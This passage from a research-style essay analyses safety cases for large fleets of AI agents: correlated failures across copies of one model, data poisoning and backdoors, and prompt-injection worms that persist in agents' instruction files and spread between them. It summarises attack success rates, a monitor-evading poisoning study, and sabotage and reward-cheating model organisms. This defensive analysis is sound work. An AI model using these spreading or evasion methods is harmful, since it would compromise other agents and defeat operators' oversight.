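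*Spread dies out* if each compromised agent compromises, on average, fewer than one other (R below 1). Testers could estimate R by hijacking a few agents in a realistic copy of the fleet and counting how many others are compromised as a result. The copy must reproduce which agents write to which others and which shared notes each agent reads. The strongest defeater is that an average can hide one unusually well-connected agent, such as the one that writes a daily summary for all the others. Experiments that start from 200 randomly chosen agents would miss that agent 99.8% of the time.

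The company also has to show that *a compromised agent can do little*. It needs a list of the permissions each agent actually holds, and tests showing that software outside the model enforces the limits, so that persuading the model doesn't remove them. The strongest defeater is that small harms add up. If each agent can spend $10,000, the whole fleet can spend $1 billion. To keep the total to $10 million with every agent compromised, the company would need a limit of $100 per agent or a single cap on the fleet's combined spending.

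The final part of the claim is that *compromised agents are detected and recalled before they do the harm*. The evidence is a series of unannounced drills that measure the time from the first simulated compromise until the last affected agent has stopped, including agents in the middle of a task. The strongest defeater is a patient attacker. Hijacked agents could go on booking meetings normally until the attacker controls several thousand, then do all their damage in ten minutes. A drill in which the simulated attacker acts immediately would not test this.

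### Which claims back one another up

The claims about entry, shared causes and spread must all hold, because the attacker can choose the route. Strong resistance to hostile email doesn't help against a poisoned update, and slow spread between agents doesn't help if one email hijacks 20,000 of them directly. Limits on what agents can do and fast recall are backups, since either might still keep the loss below $10 million if an attacker takes over thousands of agents.

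This example uses invented numbers. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that would take over more than 1,000 agents if nobody stopped it is 2% through hostile content, 3% through a shared component or the management layer, and 1% through spread. The chance of at least one such attack in a year is then at most 6%. Suppose also that the limits on agents fail in one in five of these attacks, and that recall comes too late in one in five. If those two failures are independent, the yearly chance of losing more than $10 million is at most 6% × 1/5 × 1/5, or 0.24%.

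They are related if the attacker has taken over the management layer, because the attacker can then raise the spending limits and switch off the monitors. If such takeovers make up 0.5 percentage points of the 6%, the total becomes 0.5% + (5.5% × 1/25), or 0.72%. More than two thirds of the remaining risk then comes from the management layer, and making the agents better at resisting hostile email would hardly change it. The company meets its 1% target for the loss, but it would miss a 1% target for the number of compromised agents. Spending limits don't reduce that number, so it would be 0.5% + (5.5% × 1/5), or 1.6%.

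Evidence can overlap in the same way. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* applies several checking methods to 456 recorded runs of a telecoms customer-service agent. The benchmark's own scoring flagged 231 runs as failures, and three other checkers raised the total to 407, so they found problems the benchmark had not. However, one of the three, a monitor, agreed with the benchmark on 161 runs, compared with the 93 expected by chance. The monitor was trained on the benchmark's labels, so its agreement does not independently confirm the benchmark's results. The office company would be counting the same evidence twice if it trained a monitor on its red team's attacks and then cited the monitor's success against those attacks as separate evidence.

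### From test results to a yearly risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a worked model for such a case. Its hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm, and wants to show that its safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold. The attacker is the assistant's own user, so the danger differs from hijacking, but the paper shows how to turn red-team results into a risk estimate.

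Experts write a set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers to them, and the developer records how long each person spends evading the safeguards and how many requests they fulfil. The developer doesn't ban accounts during the main test, because bans would leave the red-teamers little time to attack. A separate team finds out how long a banned user needs to get a new account, and the developer adds that time to the results.

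The next step is to work out how much this delay matters. Suppose a novice needs answers to 100 requests and would make five a day, which takes 20 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the novice reaches on day 80 the chance of success that an unprotected assistant would have given on day 20. Many people will have given up by then. With symbols changed to avoid a clash with those above, the yearly risk is

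R = a × D × ∫ s(t) w(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts in a year, D is the damage from a successful one, s(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds, and w(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The integral is just the average chance of success per attempt. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant, and what is left is the assistant's contribution.

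The developer keeps testing after release and promises to fix a rising risk within a month. To check that a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and its result is only as good as the experts' guesses about how many people will try to misuse the system and for how long. The model is useful mainly because the developer has to state what a red-team result implies about the risk.

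A fleet operator could borrow the idea of measuring effort. Suppose red-teamers need 400 hours, at $200 an hour, to find an attack that hijacks more than 1,000 of the office agents. That costs $80,000, which is too much for the novices in the misuse case, who have less than $30,000, but worthwhile for a criminal group that expects to make $2 million. The same test result could therefore support a claim that the fleet resists lone amateurs, but not that it resists organised crime.

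Several of the misuse case's assumptions fail for a fleet. Clymer and colleagues treat attempts as independent, but an attacker can reuse one successful attack across a fleet. They dismiss data poisoning because nobody able to poison a model is likely to want to help novices make pathogens, and they think it unlikely that any outsider has both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. People who want to control a fleet have a motive to poison its models and remove their safeguards. Account bans also don't stop someone who attacks by email, because that attacker has no account to ban.

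The biggest difference is how little time there is to respond. The malicious LiteLLM packages spread within hours, so having a month to respond would not help. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving harms as an open problem, but these harms are the main problem for a fleet. The office company needs limits that work before anyone notices the attack.

### Arguing towards the answer you want

Feakins and colleagues would probably object if the office company wrote this argument only after building its fleet. In safety engineering, the argument comes out of a longer process in which developers identify hazards, remove the ones they can, reduce the others and keep a log of what they did. Without that process, a safety case can become what critics call "paper safety", a document that approves decisions already made without scrutinising them. For example, early in the design someone might ask whether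 the office agents need a shared memory. Leaving it out would completely close one route by which a compromise could spread, which later testing can't do.

The criticism only partly fits the misuse case. Clymer and colleagues do take the assistant as given and add safeguards around it, but the developer in their case keeps testing for as long as the assistant is in use. Feakins and colleagues' own example has a different weakness. Its top-level goal is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", with no probability or time limit, so it resembles the absolute claim that nobody can hijack a fleet.

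A more basic worry is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will find reasons to think so. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for their effect on researchers' thinking and would prefer that developers focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case includes collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This answers only half of the objection, because a team that has gathered evidence for two years still wants to release its product, and may want to more than it did at the start.

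Having other people argue the opposite seems a better remedy. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months trying to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not safe to deploy. They wrote three "counter-cases", each a structured argument against part of DeepMind's safety case. They concluded that the tests gave moderate support to narrow claims about the tasks tested, but only weak support to the claim that the model lacked the relevant abilities in real use. They did not have DeepMind's hazard analysis or a full description of the system, and could not tell whether the safety case had influenced the release. An operator that wants a better review would have to give outsiders more access and let them choose which routes of attack to examine.

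Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that an executive could approve a fluent, AI-written safety case without understanding it. They propose that the decision-maker sign a statement of what they understand and take tests on it, such as predicting how the system would behave or saying what would change their mind. The researchers had designed such tests but not yet given them to anyone.

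They also note that someone could attack the systems that produce the safety evidence. If the office agents summarise incident logs for the safety team, for example, an attacker who has hijacked them can make the logs look reassuring. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) similarly warns that AI tools may select, summarise or produce the evidence in a safety case. The office company should take its evidence from records that no agent in the fleet can edit.

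### How much confidence the argument deserves

The 1% in the company's claim describes the fleet's risk, while confidence is the probability that the argument establishes that figure. Suppose the company is 95% confident, and that if the argument is wrong, the true yearly chance of a loss above $10 million is 20%. The overall chance is then (0.95 × 1%) + (0.05 × 20%), or 1.95%, almost twice the stated figure. Slightly over half of that 1.95% comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

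Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence for a small piece of a safety case about AI-enabled cyberattacks. They used the method from *Assurance 2.0* (2020), by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in which developers check the logic and deal with the defeaters before they calculate anything. It includes two formulas for a claim that depends on several others. The product method multiplies the confidence in each, which assumes that they are independent. The sum-of-doubts method subtracts the sum of the doubts from one, which gives a lower bound. If the office company's argument needed all five of its smaller claims and the company had 95% confidence in each, the product method would give 77% and the sum of doubts 75%.

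Longer arguments give lower overall confidence. The piece that Barrett and colleagues examined had only seven components, but each needed about 99.3% confidence to give 95% overall, which they thought would be extremely difficult to reach. If all 317 nodes in the cruise-control case were independent claims that had to hold, 99.9% confidence in each would give only 73% overall. Backups raise overall confidence because the argument can survive the loss of one of them, but both formulas need adjustment to account for this.

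Few practitioners trust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves think the absolute values mean little and recommend using the numbers for comparisons. The office company could reasonably use them to decide, for instance, whether a month's work would do more good on the management layer or on the monitor.

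A simpler method is to count defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes "Baconian probabilities", which report how many of the known defeaters the developer has resolved, such as 38 out of 40. The score doesn't reflect how serious the unresolved defeaters are, and a developer can improve it by listing trivial defeaters and resolving them. *Organising Trajectory Evidence* uses a ledger that marks each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed, so a reader can at least see where the gaps are.

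A short list of unresolved defeaters is probably more useful than a percentage to the person who has to approve the fleet. Assurance 2.0 requires someone to assess the risk from each remaining doubt and explicitly accept it. The office company's list would have to include the fact that all 100,000 agents run the same model.

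## Why copies of one model do not fail independently

Suppose that ten of the office company's agents each have a 1% chance of obeying an attacker in a given week. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same week is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is negligible. Now suppose that a tenth of each agent's 1% comes from a shared cause, meaning one fault or event that makes them all fail together, such as a poisoned model update. The chance that all ten fail is then about 0.1%, which is 10¹⁷ times as high, even though each agent's own chance of failing is still 1%.

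### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers met this problem in the 1970s, when they had to work out how much safety a second or third backup pump adds. Their simplest answer, the beta-factor model, splits each component's failure probability q in two. A share β comes from causes that disable every component at once, and the rest strikes components separately. With n components,

P(all fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

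In the example, β is 0.1 and q is 0.01. With ten agents, the first term is 0.001 and the second is about 3 × 10⁻²¹, so almost all the risk comes from the shared cause. Going from two agents to ten lowers the total only from 0.00108 to 0.00100.

A company can't tell from the average failure rate whether its agents fail independently or together. If 100,000 agents fail independently at 1% a week, the number of failures will nearly always lie between 900 and 1,100. If a tenth of each agent's failure risk instead comes from a cause that makes all of them fail at once (β = 0.1), about 900 agents fail in 999 weeks out of 1,000, and all 100,000 fail in the remaining week. The average is about 1,000 failures a week in both cases.

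Engineers estimate β by counting the shared failures in records of past breakdowns. That is reasonable for pumps, which keep failing for much the same reasons. But an attacker who wants the whole fleet will look for failures that the agents share, so β could be close to 1 for deliberate attacks even if the company's own records put it at 0.1. The beta-factor model also assumes that a cause affects either one component or all of them, whereas a hostile email might work on 30% of copies.

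The formula is still useful for showing how much independence a claim needs. To claim a one-in-a-million chance of joint failure in the example, the company would have to show that no more than one failure in 10,000 is shared, and it will probably never see enough failures to measure that.

### How alike agents are in practice

Copies of one model often make the same choice even when they have thousands to choose from. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running one model came online together to build a computer game. Eighteen created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, researchers asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can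 compile itself. The agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

Nobody attacked these agents, so the experiments don't show how often one hostile text would hijack them all. Anthropic also expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run the same model. The office agents read different mailboxes, but they share a model, a system prompt and a set of tools, and an attacker who sends them all the same email removes some of the remaining variation.

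Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured joint failure directly. Two agents worked in turn on retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and ordinary code graded the results. The first agent always ran the same Mistral model. The second ran that model, a smaller Mistral model or Google's Gemma. Each pairing completed 6,000 tasks.

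| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, measured | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 784 |
| Smaller Mistral model | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 131 |
| Google's Gemma | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 107 |

When two agents ran copies of one model, both failed on 90% of the tasks that either failed. The odds ratio compares the second agent's odds of failing when the first has failed with its odds when the first has succeeded, and it would be 1 if the failures were independent. Pairing different models lowered the ratio a great deal, but choosing them from different companies had no reliable further effect. Even with Gemma, both agents failed on 33.1% of tasks, only slightly better than 36.3%.

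Two copies still overlapped on about 83% of failures when neither saw the other's output, so the first agent handing bad work to the second could explain only part of the overlap. Some tasks may be hard for every model. The models were also small, the researchers ran them with little randomness, and no task contained an attack. The 90% overlap is therefore a poor estimate of how often a hijacking would succeed on two copies at once, but it is good evidence against multiplying failure rates.

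Different programs can fail on the same inputs if they learn from the same data. *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a triage study in which the "agents" were a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier, two conventional machine-learning methods with no language model involved. They rated the severity of 82,332 records of network traffic. Both were wrong on the same 13.4% of records, 3.53 times the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent.

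When the two disagreed, the system took the more severe rating. Under this rule, 91% of the remaining dangerous errors, in which the system rated an attack too mild, came from cases where the two agreed. Enlarging the random forest made it slightly more accurate but lowered the disagreement rate from 15.3% to 13.8%. A company that has two agents check each other, and calls in a person only when they disagree, should likewise expect to miss errors on which the agents agree, and better models could make this problem worse.

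### Certifying a system without assuming independence

An operator could assume nothing about how failures are related. If four agents each succeed 75% of the time, the chance that all four succeed could then be anything from 0 to 75%. The lower limit of 0 is correct, but it gives the operator no assurance that all four will succeed.

Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow this range with measurements. They run the agents on the same tasks, record how often each agent, each pair and each group of three succeeds, and put a confidence interval around each rate. A program then searches all the patterns of joint success and failure that fit the intervals for the one in which all four agents succeed together least often. They certify that lowest rate. It holds at the chosen confidence level however the failures are related, because the true pattern is among those searched.

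In a trial with four copies of one model and 717 tasks, all four succeeded on 53.3% of them. The method certified 24.6% when it used only single agents and pairs, and 41.2% when it also used groups of three. An operator who can run the complete system on every task can count successes directly and doesn't need the method.

The usual alternative is to fit a standard statistical model of correlation, but this can give badly wrong results. The paper constructs two patterns for three agents, with identical success rates for every agent and every pair. The chance that all three succeed is 39.2% in the first pattern and 33.0% in the second, but the standard model gives 39.2% for both. When the second pattern was the true one, the model's lower limit was too high in 64% of trials with 250 observations and in 99% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the estimate around the wrong value.

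The certificate is valid only if tasks arrive as independent draws from one unchanging mix. It does not apply to a new model version, a different mix of tasks or a rearranged system. An attacker changes the mix on purpose, so a certificate based on refund requests is weak evidence of how the system handles hostile email. To cover attacks, the test tasks would have to include attacks as good as the real ones.

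Markov's inequality also gives a much cruder limit for a large fleet, with no assumption about correlation. Suppose the office company could show that each agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of compromise in a year. On average, no more than 10 of its 100,000 agents would then be compromised. The chance that 1,000 or more are compromised can't exceed 10/1,000, or 1%, because otherwise those incidents alone would push the average above 10. That would just about meet the company's target. The hard part is showing the 1 in 10,000 figure, which has to include shared causes. A poisoned update with a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000 would exceed that figure on its own.

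### Losses that do not shrink as the fleet grows

Insurers can cover many houses because most fires are separate events, so the average loss per house becomes more predictable as the number of houses grows. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) shows why this fails for agents whose failures share a cause. The manuscript, dated August 2026, gives the personal views of two researchers at the US Federal Reserve.

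They split each agent's loss into two parts. A shared event happens with probability b and costs M per agent, averaged over the fleet. Each agent also has losses of its own, which are independent of the others' and average μ. The measure of risk is expected shortfall, which at the 99% level is the average loss in the worst 1% of years. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

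M × b / 0.01 + μ

provided that b is no more than 1%. If the office company's agents each lose $10,000 in a shared event that has a 0.5% chance of happening in a year, and $2 a year otherwise, the result is $5,002 per agent. The ordinary yearly average is only $52. Without the shared event, the figure for bad years would fall towards $2 as the fleet grew. With it, adding agents never brings the figure below $5,002, and the total for 100,000 agents is about $500 million.

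The mathematics is sound and resembles what banks have long used for loan portfolios. The result depends mostly on the assumption that each agent loses M in a shared event, however many agents there are. A cap on the fleet's combined spending would break that assumption, because the loss per agent would then fall as the fleet grew. Nagaraj and Lee call their numbers illustrative and say estimating real ones is the main open problem.

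The analysis also covers an attacker who chooses the target. Corrupting a shared component pays more when more agents use it, while the cost of the attack stays the same. Suppose the attack costs $2 million more than hijacking a single agent and brings in $100 per agent. It is then worthwhile only against fleets of more than about 20,000. The firm with 5,000 assistants would be too small to target this way, but the office company would be large enough. Above that size, the attacker tries harder as the fleet grows, so both b and the bad-year loss per agent rise.

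This holds only if the cost stays fixed, but larger operators may be better defended. The threshold is also little reassurance for small firms, because the attacker's gain depends on everyone who uses the component. In the LiteLLM case, that meant thousands of unrelated projects.

### Backdoors and poisoned training data

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can plant one by data poisoning, which means adding examples to the model's training data. Every copy of the model then shares the same cause of failure, but none shows it in ordinary use, and the attacker chooses when to trigger it. In the beta-factor model, β, the fraction of failures that come from a shared cause, is 1, while the failure rate measured in tests is zero.

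More testing doesn't help much. If the trigger is a ten-character password of lower-case letters and digits, a million random guesses have about a 1 in 3.7 billion chance of including it.

The attacker also doesn't need to control much of the data. Souly and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that about 250 poisoned documents could compromise models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attack worked about as well on the largest models, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The number may not hold for frontier models, which are far bigger, but a developer can't assume that a large training set will make a few poisoned documents harmless.

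*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can even make poisoned data effective. The researchers told a small model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained on only these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

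Their explanation is that the name and the number task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so training links the hidden German habit to the task. The clean lists have the same task without the habit, so training can only link the habit to the name. The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating a grader, all under a prompt that asked for cheating. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions. When they mixed in clean examples, the rate rose to 15.7%, with no real change under a normal prompt.

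This is a problem for anyone who screens data one batch at a time. Someone reading the poisoned lists would see only numbers, and a more careful screener who trained a test model on the batch would also find nothing wrong. Clarke and colleagues used two language models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a small image classifier. They have not tested pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They suggest removing features that identify where data came from, but have not tried it.

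Other work also shows that screening can miss harmful data:

- Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, built a poisoning attack that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example.
- *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) removed the harmful actions from records used to train agents, and the misalignment remained.
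- At Anthropic, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, had Claude write training data that would pass a monitor similar to the company's own and still make a small model misaligned. Claude succeeded after enough attempts. It could practise against the monitor, which most attackers could not, and the monitor is just one of Anthropic's defences.

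Better screening catches some of what ordinary moderation misses. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used AI models to predict which examples in a set of chat data would cause misalignment. The data already passes OpenAI's filter for training data, yet removing the flagged examples often reduced the misalignment that training caused. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) calculates how training on an example would change the model, then compares this with the changes that unsafe behaviour produces. It ignores what the example looks like, which makes sense because bad data can look harmless. But the screener needs samples of the unsafe behaviour, which it won't have for an unknown backdoor.

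Developers can also examine the finished model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on five models, three of which had been trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of the harmless ones. But the three models had not been trained to hide their sabotage, and backdoors are designed to be hidden.

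Screening and audits can therefore support a claim that known kinds of poison are rare and that planting a new kind takes skill. They can't show that a model has no backdoor. A safety case would also need evidence about who could contribute training data and who approved it. The office company buys its model, so it has to get this evidence from the developer.

### Mixing models

Using several different models may not solve this problem, because separately written programs can also fail on the same inputs. Software engineers once hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having separate teams write versions that would vote on the output, expecting their mistakes to be unrelated. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and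 the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. Yet at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than would be expected if they failed independently. On a few of those inputs, as many as eight versions failed.

AI models probably have more in common than those students' programs, since their developers use overlapping data and similar methods. The small improvement from adding Gemma fits this. McDonnell and colleagues also tried replacing one of their classifiers with a third type. This helped on network traffic, where the new classifier made different mistakes, but not on hospital readmissions, where it made mostly the same ones.

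There is less evidence about deliberate attacks. In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimised text to make small open models break their rules, then tried it on commercial models. It worked on GPT-3.5 most of the time and on Claude 2 only about 2% of the time. Those models are long out of date, and the attacks came from users rather than from documents an agent reads. Still, the gap between the two results suggests that operators shouldn't rely on one general figure for how often attacks transfer between models, and should measure it for the models they run.

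Poisoned data seems to transfer well between models. The attack by Draganov and colleagues worked on every model they trained on the poisoned data. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues trained several models on one harmful dataset in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026). All of them became misaligned, although the most influential examples differed somewhat between models. Two developers who train on the same public dataset could therefore end up with the same problem.

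Even when some attacks don't transfer between models, mixing models may not help with the claim the company wants to make. Suppose each model has a 2% yearly chance of meeting an attack that takes over every agent running it, and half of these attacks also work on a second model. With one model, the company has a 2% chance of losing all 100,000 agents. Splitting the fleet equally between two models lowers that chance to 1%, but raises the chance of losing at least 50,000 agents from 2% to 3%. Since the company's limit is 1,000 agents, the split makes it more likely to exceed that limit. To keep a successful attack on one model within the limit by diversity alone, the company would need to split the fleet equally among 100 models.

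A second model helps more as a check on the first. If every payment needs approval from an agent on a different model, the attacker has to fool both, and under the same assumptions the chance falls from 2% to 1%. This requires both models to be good enough for the job.

Using several different models is also expensive, because the company has to red-team each one separately, and again whenever it changes. If one round of testing costs $80,000 and each model gets a new version every two months, testing one model costs $480,000 a year and testing five costs $2.4 million. Each extra supplier adds staff and updates that an attacker could corrupt. A second-choice model may also be worse at the work, as the smaller Mistral model was.

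Different models can still fail together if they load the same software package or use the same credentials. Nagaraj and Lee prove that they can fail together even with no common component, if agents copy each other more when conditions are bad. For example, purchasing agents might normally check a supplier themselves but follow their colleagues' choices when they are short of time. One bad choice could then spread through the fleet even if every agent runs a different model. The proof doesn't show that real agents behave this way, but an operator could test for it by putting a mixed fleet under time pressure.

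## Compromise that spreads from agent to agent

Agents in a fleet constantly read each other's output, so hostile instructions can spread from one hijacked agent to the next through ordinary messages and documents, even between agents that run different models.

### How a compromise survives and moves on

Most agents retain nothing from a conversation once it ends, so their software loads a few files at the start of each session, such as standing instructions, a task list and notes from earlier work. If a hijacked agent writes the attacker's instructions into one of these files, the next session loads them too.

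Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, break the spread into five steps. An agent reads hostile text and saves some version of it in a file. Later, its software loads the file back into the model. The agent follows the instructions in the file and passes them on in a message or shared document, where a second agent reads them and the cycle starts again. For example, one office agent might copy a supplier's notes onto a project page that 20 colleagues' agents read every morning. Each step uses only permissions the agents already have. Zha and Wang argue that reading can be more dangerous than writing, because hostile text in a file does no harm until a model that can act on it reads it.

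How often an idea spreads from agent to agent depends heavily on the file in which it is saved. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied self-spreading ideas among agents that lost their conversations after each meeting. Agents that had saved the idea in a file that becomes part of their system prompt converted the next agent 55% of the time. Agents that had saved it elsewhere did so 17% of the time, mostly because they never passed it on.

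Removing an agent's memory reduces the spread of harmful goals but doesn't stop it. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), agents with harmful goals passed them on to later agents, and the goals survived 100 unrelated sessions. An AI auditor cut the rate of spread from 71% to 34%. Removing the memory cut it to 11%, and some spread remained because some agents used ordinary files instead.

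### The reproduction number

Whether a compromise dies out depends on the reproduction number R, the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for diseases. In the simplest case,

R = c × q

where c is the number of agents that a compromised agent contacts before it recovers or someone cleans it up, and q is the chance that each of them succumbs. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, calculate c as the rate of contacts divided by the rate of recovery, so cleaning up compromised agents twice as fast halves R.

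Suppose a compromised office agent contacts 20 others and compromises 4% of them on average. R is then 0.8. The first agent compromises an average of 0.8 others, those compromise 0.64, and so on, so the average total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents. In about 45% of cases the first agent compromises no others, while a few outbreaks reach several dozen agents.

If 6% succumb, R is 1.2 and the sum grows without limit. An outbreak can still die out early by luck. Let s be the chance that a single entry grows into a large outbreak. If agents contact each other at random in a very large fleet,

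1 − s = e^(−Rs)

The left side is the chance that the outbreak dies out. The right side is the chance that none of the agents the first one compromises starts a large outbreak of its own. With R at 1.2, s is about 0.31, so about 31% of single entries lead to a large outbreak. In this model, a large outbreak that nobody stops also reaches about 31% of the fleet, or 31,000 of the company's 100,000 agents. When q was two percentage points lower, a single entry led to an average of 5 compromised agents.

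### Many entries, hubs and repeated attempts

Even when R is below 1, an attacker who starts in many places can exceed the company's limit of 1,000 compromised agents. With R at 0.8, 200 entries lead to about 1,000 compromised agents. With R at 0.95, each entry leads to 20, so 50 entries produce the same total. Above the threshold, an attacker with ten entries has about a 98% chance that at least one leads to a large outbreak.

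Compromises close together may also reinforce each other. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that an agent's chance of adopting a claim follows an S-shaped curve, rising steeply once social pressure passes a certain point. A test that hijacks one agent at a time could therefore show almost no spread in a fleet where ten hijacked agents on the same team would persuade the rest. The paper also found that removing an established belief is harder than preventing it.

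Well-connected agents can push R above 1 even when the average number of contacts implies that it is lower. Suppose that 1% of the office agents are hubs that exchange messages with 515 others each, and the rest exchange messages with 15. The average is still 20, so the simple formula still gives an R of 0.8 with q at 4%. But hubs also receive more messages, so about a quarter of newly compromised agents are hubs. A hub compromises about 20 others and an ordinary agent about 0.6, so R, averaged over newly compromised agents, is nearly 6.

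Wu and colleagues handle such differences with a matrix. Each entry is the number of agents of one type that a compromised agent of another type compromises, and R is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the outbreak eventually grows with each generation. *Contagion Networks* (2026) estimates a similar matrix for three agents that influence each other's preferences when they judge work, and reports an eigenvalue of 1.39. But the measured effects of one agent on another averaged between 0.14 and 0.30, and effects that small can't alone produce an eigenvalue above about 0.6. The rest presumably comes from each agent's influence on itself, which shouldn't count towards R. Replacing the judging model with random coin flips also still produced an average effect of 0.13, compared with 0.20 for the real model, so a company that builds such a matrix needs a similar baseline.

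Hijacked agents can also try again after a refusal. If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 11.5%. Making three attempts per target instead of one raises R, the average number of agents each hijacked agent compromises, from 0.8 to 2.3.

### Worms in the laboratory

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built one, Morris II, that spreads between email assistants. The assistants searched an archive of old emails when drafting replies. A hostile email in that archive could make an assistant leak data and copy the hostile text into its reply, which then entered the recipient's archive. Tom's Hardware's *AI worm infects users via AI-enabled email clients* names Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA among the models involved. *Responsible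 Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated the attack on Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024, and found that it still worked.

Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied how self-copying text, which they called Prompt Infection, spreads among agents running GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. In simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents, the number of infected agents grew slowly, then quickly, then levelled off as few clean agents remained. As a defence, they proposed labelling messages from other agents, alongside existing safeguards. Both models are long out of date, so these results are weak evidence about agents in December 2026.

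In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) moved from simulations to real agent software, testing the March 2026 version of OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal AI agents that has more than 40,000 active copies. They tried to spread the worm through a web link, an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, and a direct message. A trial counted as a success only if the target saved the worm in its instruction file, ran the attacker's command after a restart and later passed the worm on. Of 2,250 trials across five models, 63% succeeded.

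| Model | Success after one attempt | Success after up to three | New compromises per cycle, with five contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 3.9 |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 2.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 2.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 2.0 |

If the three attempts had been independent, Kimi-K2.5's rate would have risen from 22% to 53%. The actual rise was smaller, so an agent that refuses once is somewhat more likely to refuse again. Retries still matter, because if they raised q in the office fleet by the same proportion as the actual rise, R would go from 0.8 to about 1.5.

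The last column assumes that each agent meets five others per interaction cycle, a number Zhang and colleagues did not measure. It also counts only one cycle, though a compromised agent may keep spreading the worm for many. In 90 further trials, no agent removed the worm from its own file over five restarts.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that if operators cleaned up 5% of compromised agents in each cycle, at least 95% of all agents would end up compromised. Cleaning up half would leave 37% to 58% compromised, depending on the model. Their formula doesn't support their conclusion that frequent cleaning can't prevent a widespread compromise. It implies that cleaning up just over two thirds of compromised agents per cycle would end an outbreak among Kimi-K2.5 agents, and that 81% would be enough for Minimax-M2.5. Whether an operator could work that fast depends on how long a cycle lasts.

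The worm also weakened as models reworded it. In chains of up to five agents, it spread an average of 3.0 steps through direct messages and 4.8 through add-ons, which agents pass on unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues tested several defences on four of the models:

- Written warnings in the agents' instruction files cut success from 65% to 55% when they gave general advice, and to 37% when they told agents never to change those files at an outsider's request.
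- Restrictions on shell commands stopped the attacker's command from running, but the worm still installed itself in 75% of trials and passed itself on in 70%. Agents that looked harmless kept spreading it.
- A sandbox that discarded every file change at the end of the session stopped the worm completely. Presumably it would also discard any useful notes the agent had saved there.

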